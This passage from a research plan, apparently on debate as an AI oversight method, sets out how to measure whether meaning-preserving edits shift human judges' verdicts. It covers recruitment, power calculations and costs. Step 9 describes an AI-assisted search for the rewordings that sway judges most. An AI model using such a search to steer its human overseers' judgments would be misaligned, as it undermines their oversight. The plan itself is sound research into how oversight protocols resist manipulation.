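3. **Check the meaning.** Separate readers compare the versions and answer questions about what each implies. Replace any edit that fails a rule set in advance.
4. **Publish the plan.** State the 2-point limit for a negligible shift, the mixed model and the reasons for excluding a judge before anyone reads a debate.
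5. **Collect the verdicts.** Recruit about 1,400 judges, expecting 1,200 to finish. Each reads ten debates and reads them again a week later in a new order. For each debate, a computer picks one of four sequences at random: original twice, edited twice, original then edited, or edited then original. After each reading, the judge chooses a side and states a probability. Judges earn a bonus for correct verdicts but learn the answers only at the end.
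6. **Estimate the verdict shift.** The first readings form a one-version experiment that memory cannot affect, and they measure the shift to within about 2 points either way. The pairs with one reading of each version give about 80% power for the equivalence test, if the true average shift is zero, 15% of verdicts change, and the edit's effect varies between debates and between judges by about 5 points.
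7. **Estimate the extra flips.** Compare the 6,000 pairs that contain an edit with the 6,000 that do not. This can detect an excess of about 2 points.
8. **Measure the response to stated probabilities.** Another 200 judges each read eight short arguments in which one subclaim's probability is 95%, 90%, 80% or 60%. If individual verdicts vary by about 20 points, this gives the slope to within about 0.07.
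9. **Search for the worst case.** For 30 of the debates, AI judges score 200 rewordings that have passed the meaning check. Fifty people judge each of the five highest-scoring rewordings and five random others. The winner and the original then go to 100 new judges each, which measures the average gain to within about 4 points. Repeat this last test with an opponent who has read the winning version and can reply to it.

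At three minutes per reading, the main experiment takes about 1,200 hours of judges' time. At $18 an hour, the rate in the detective-story study, that costs roughly $22,000 before bonuses and fees. The search takes about 1,050 hours, plus 300 for the version in which the opponent can reply.
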